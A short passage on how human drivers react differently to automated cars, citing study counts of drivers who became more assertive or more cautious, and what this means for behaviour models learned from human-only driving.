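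People may drive differently around automated cars, as Wen and colleagues found with Waymo's, but not all in the same way. Of the 13 participants in Scarì and colleagues' study who noticed a difference, 5 said they took the initiative, such as by speeding up to get ahead, and 7 said they became more cautious. Weights learned from how these drivers behave around other human drivers could therefore be wrong in either direction.
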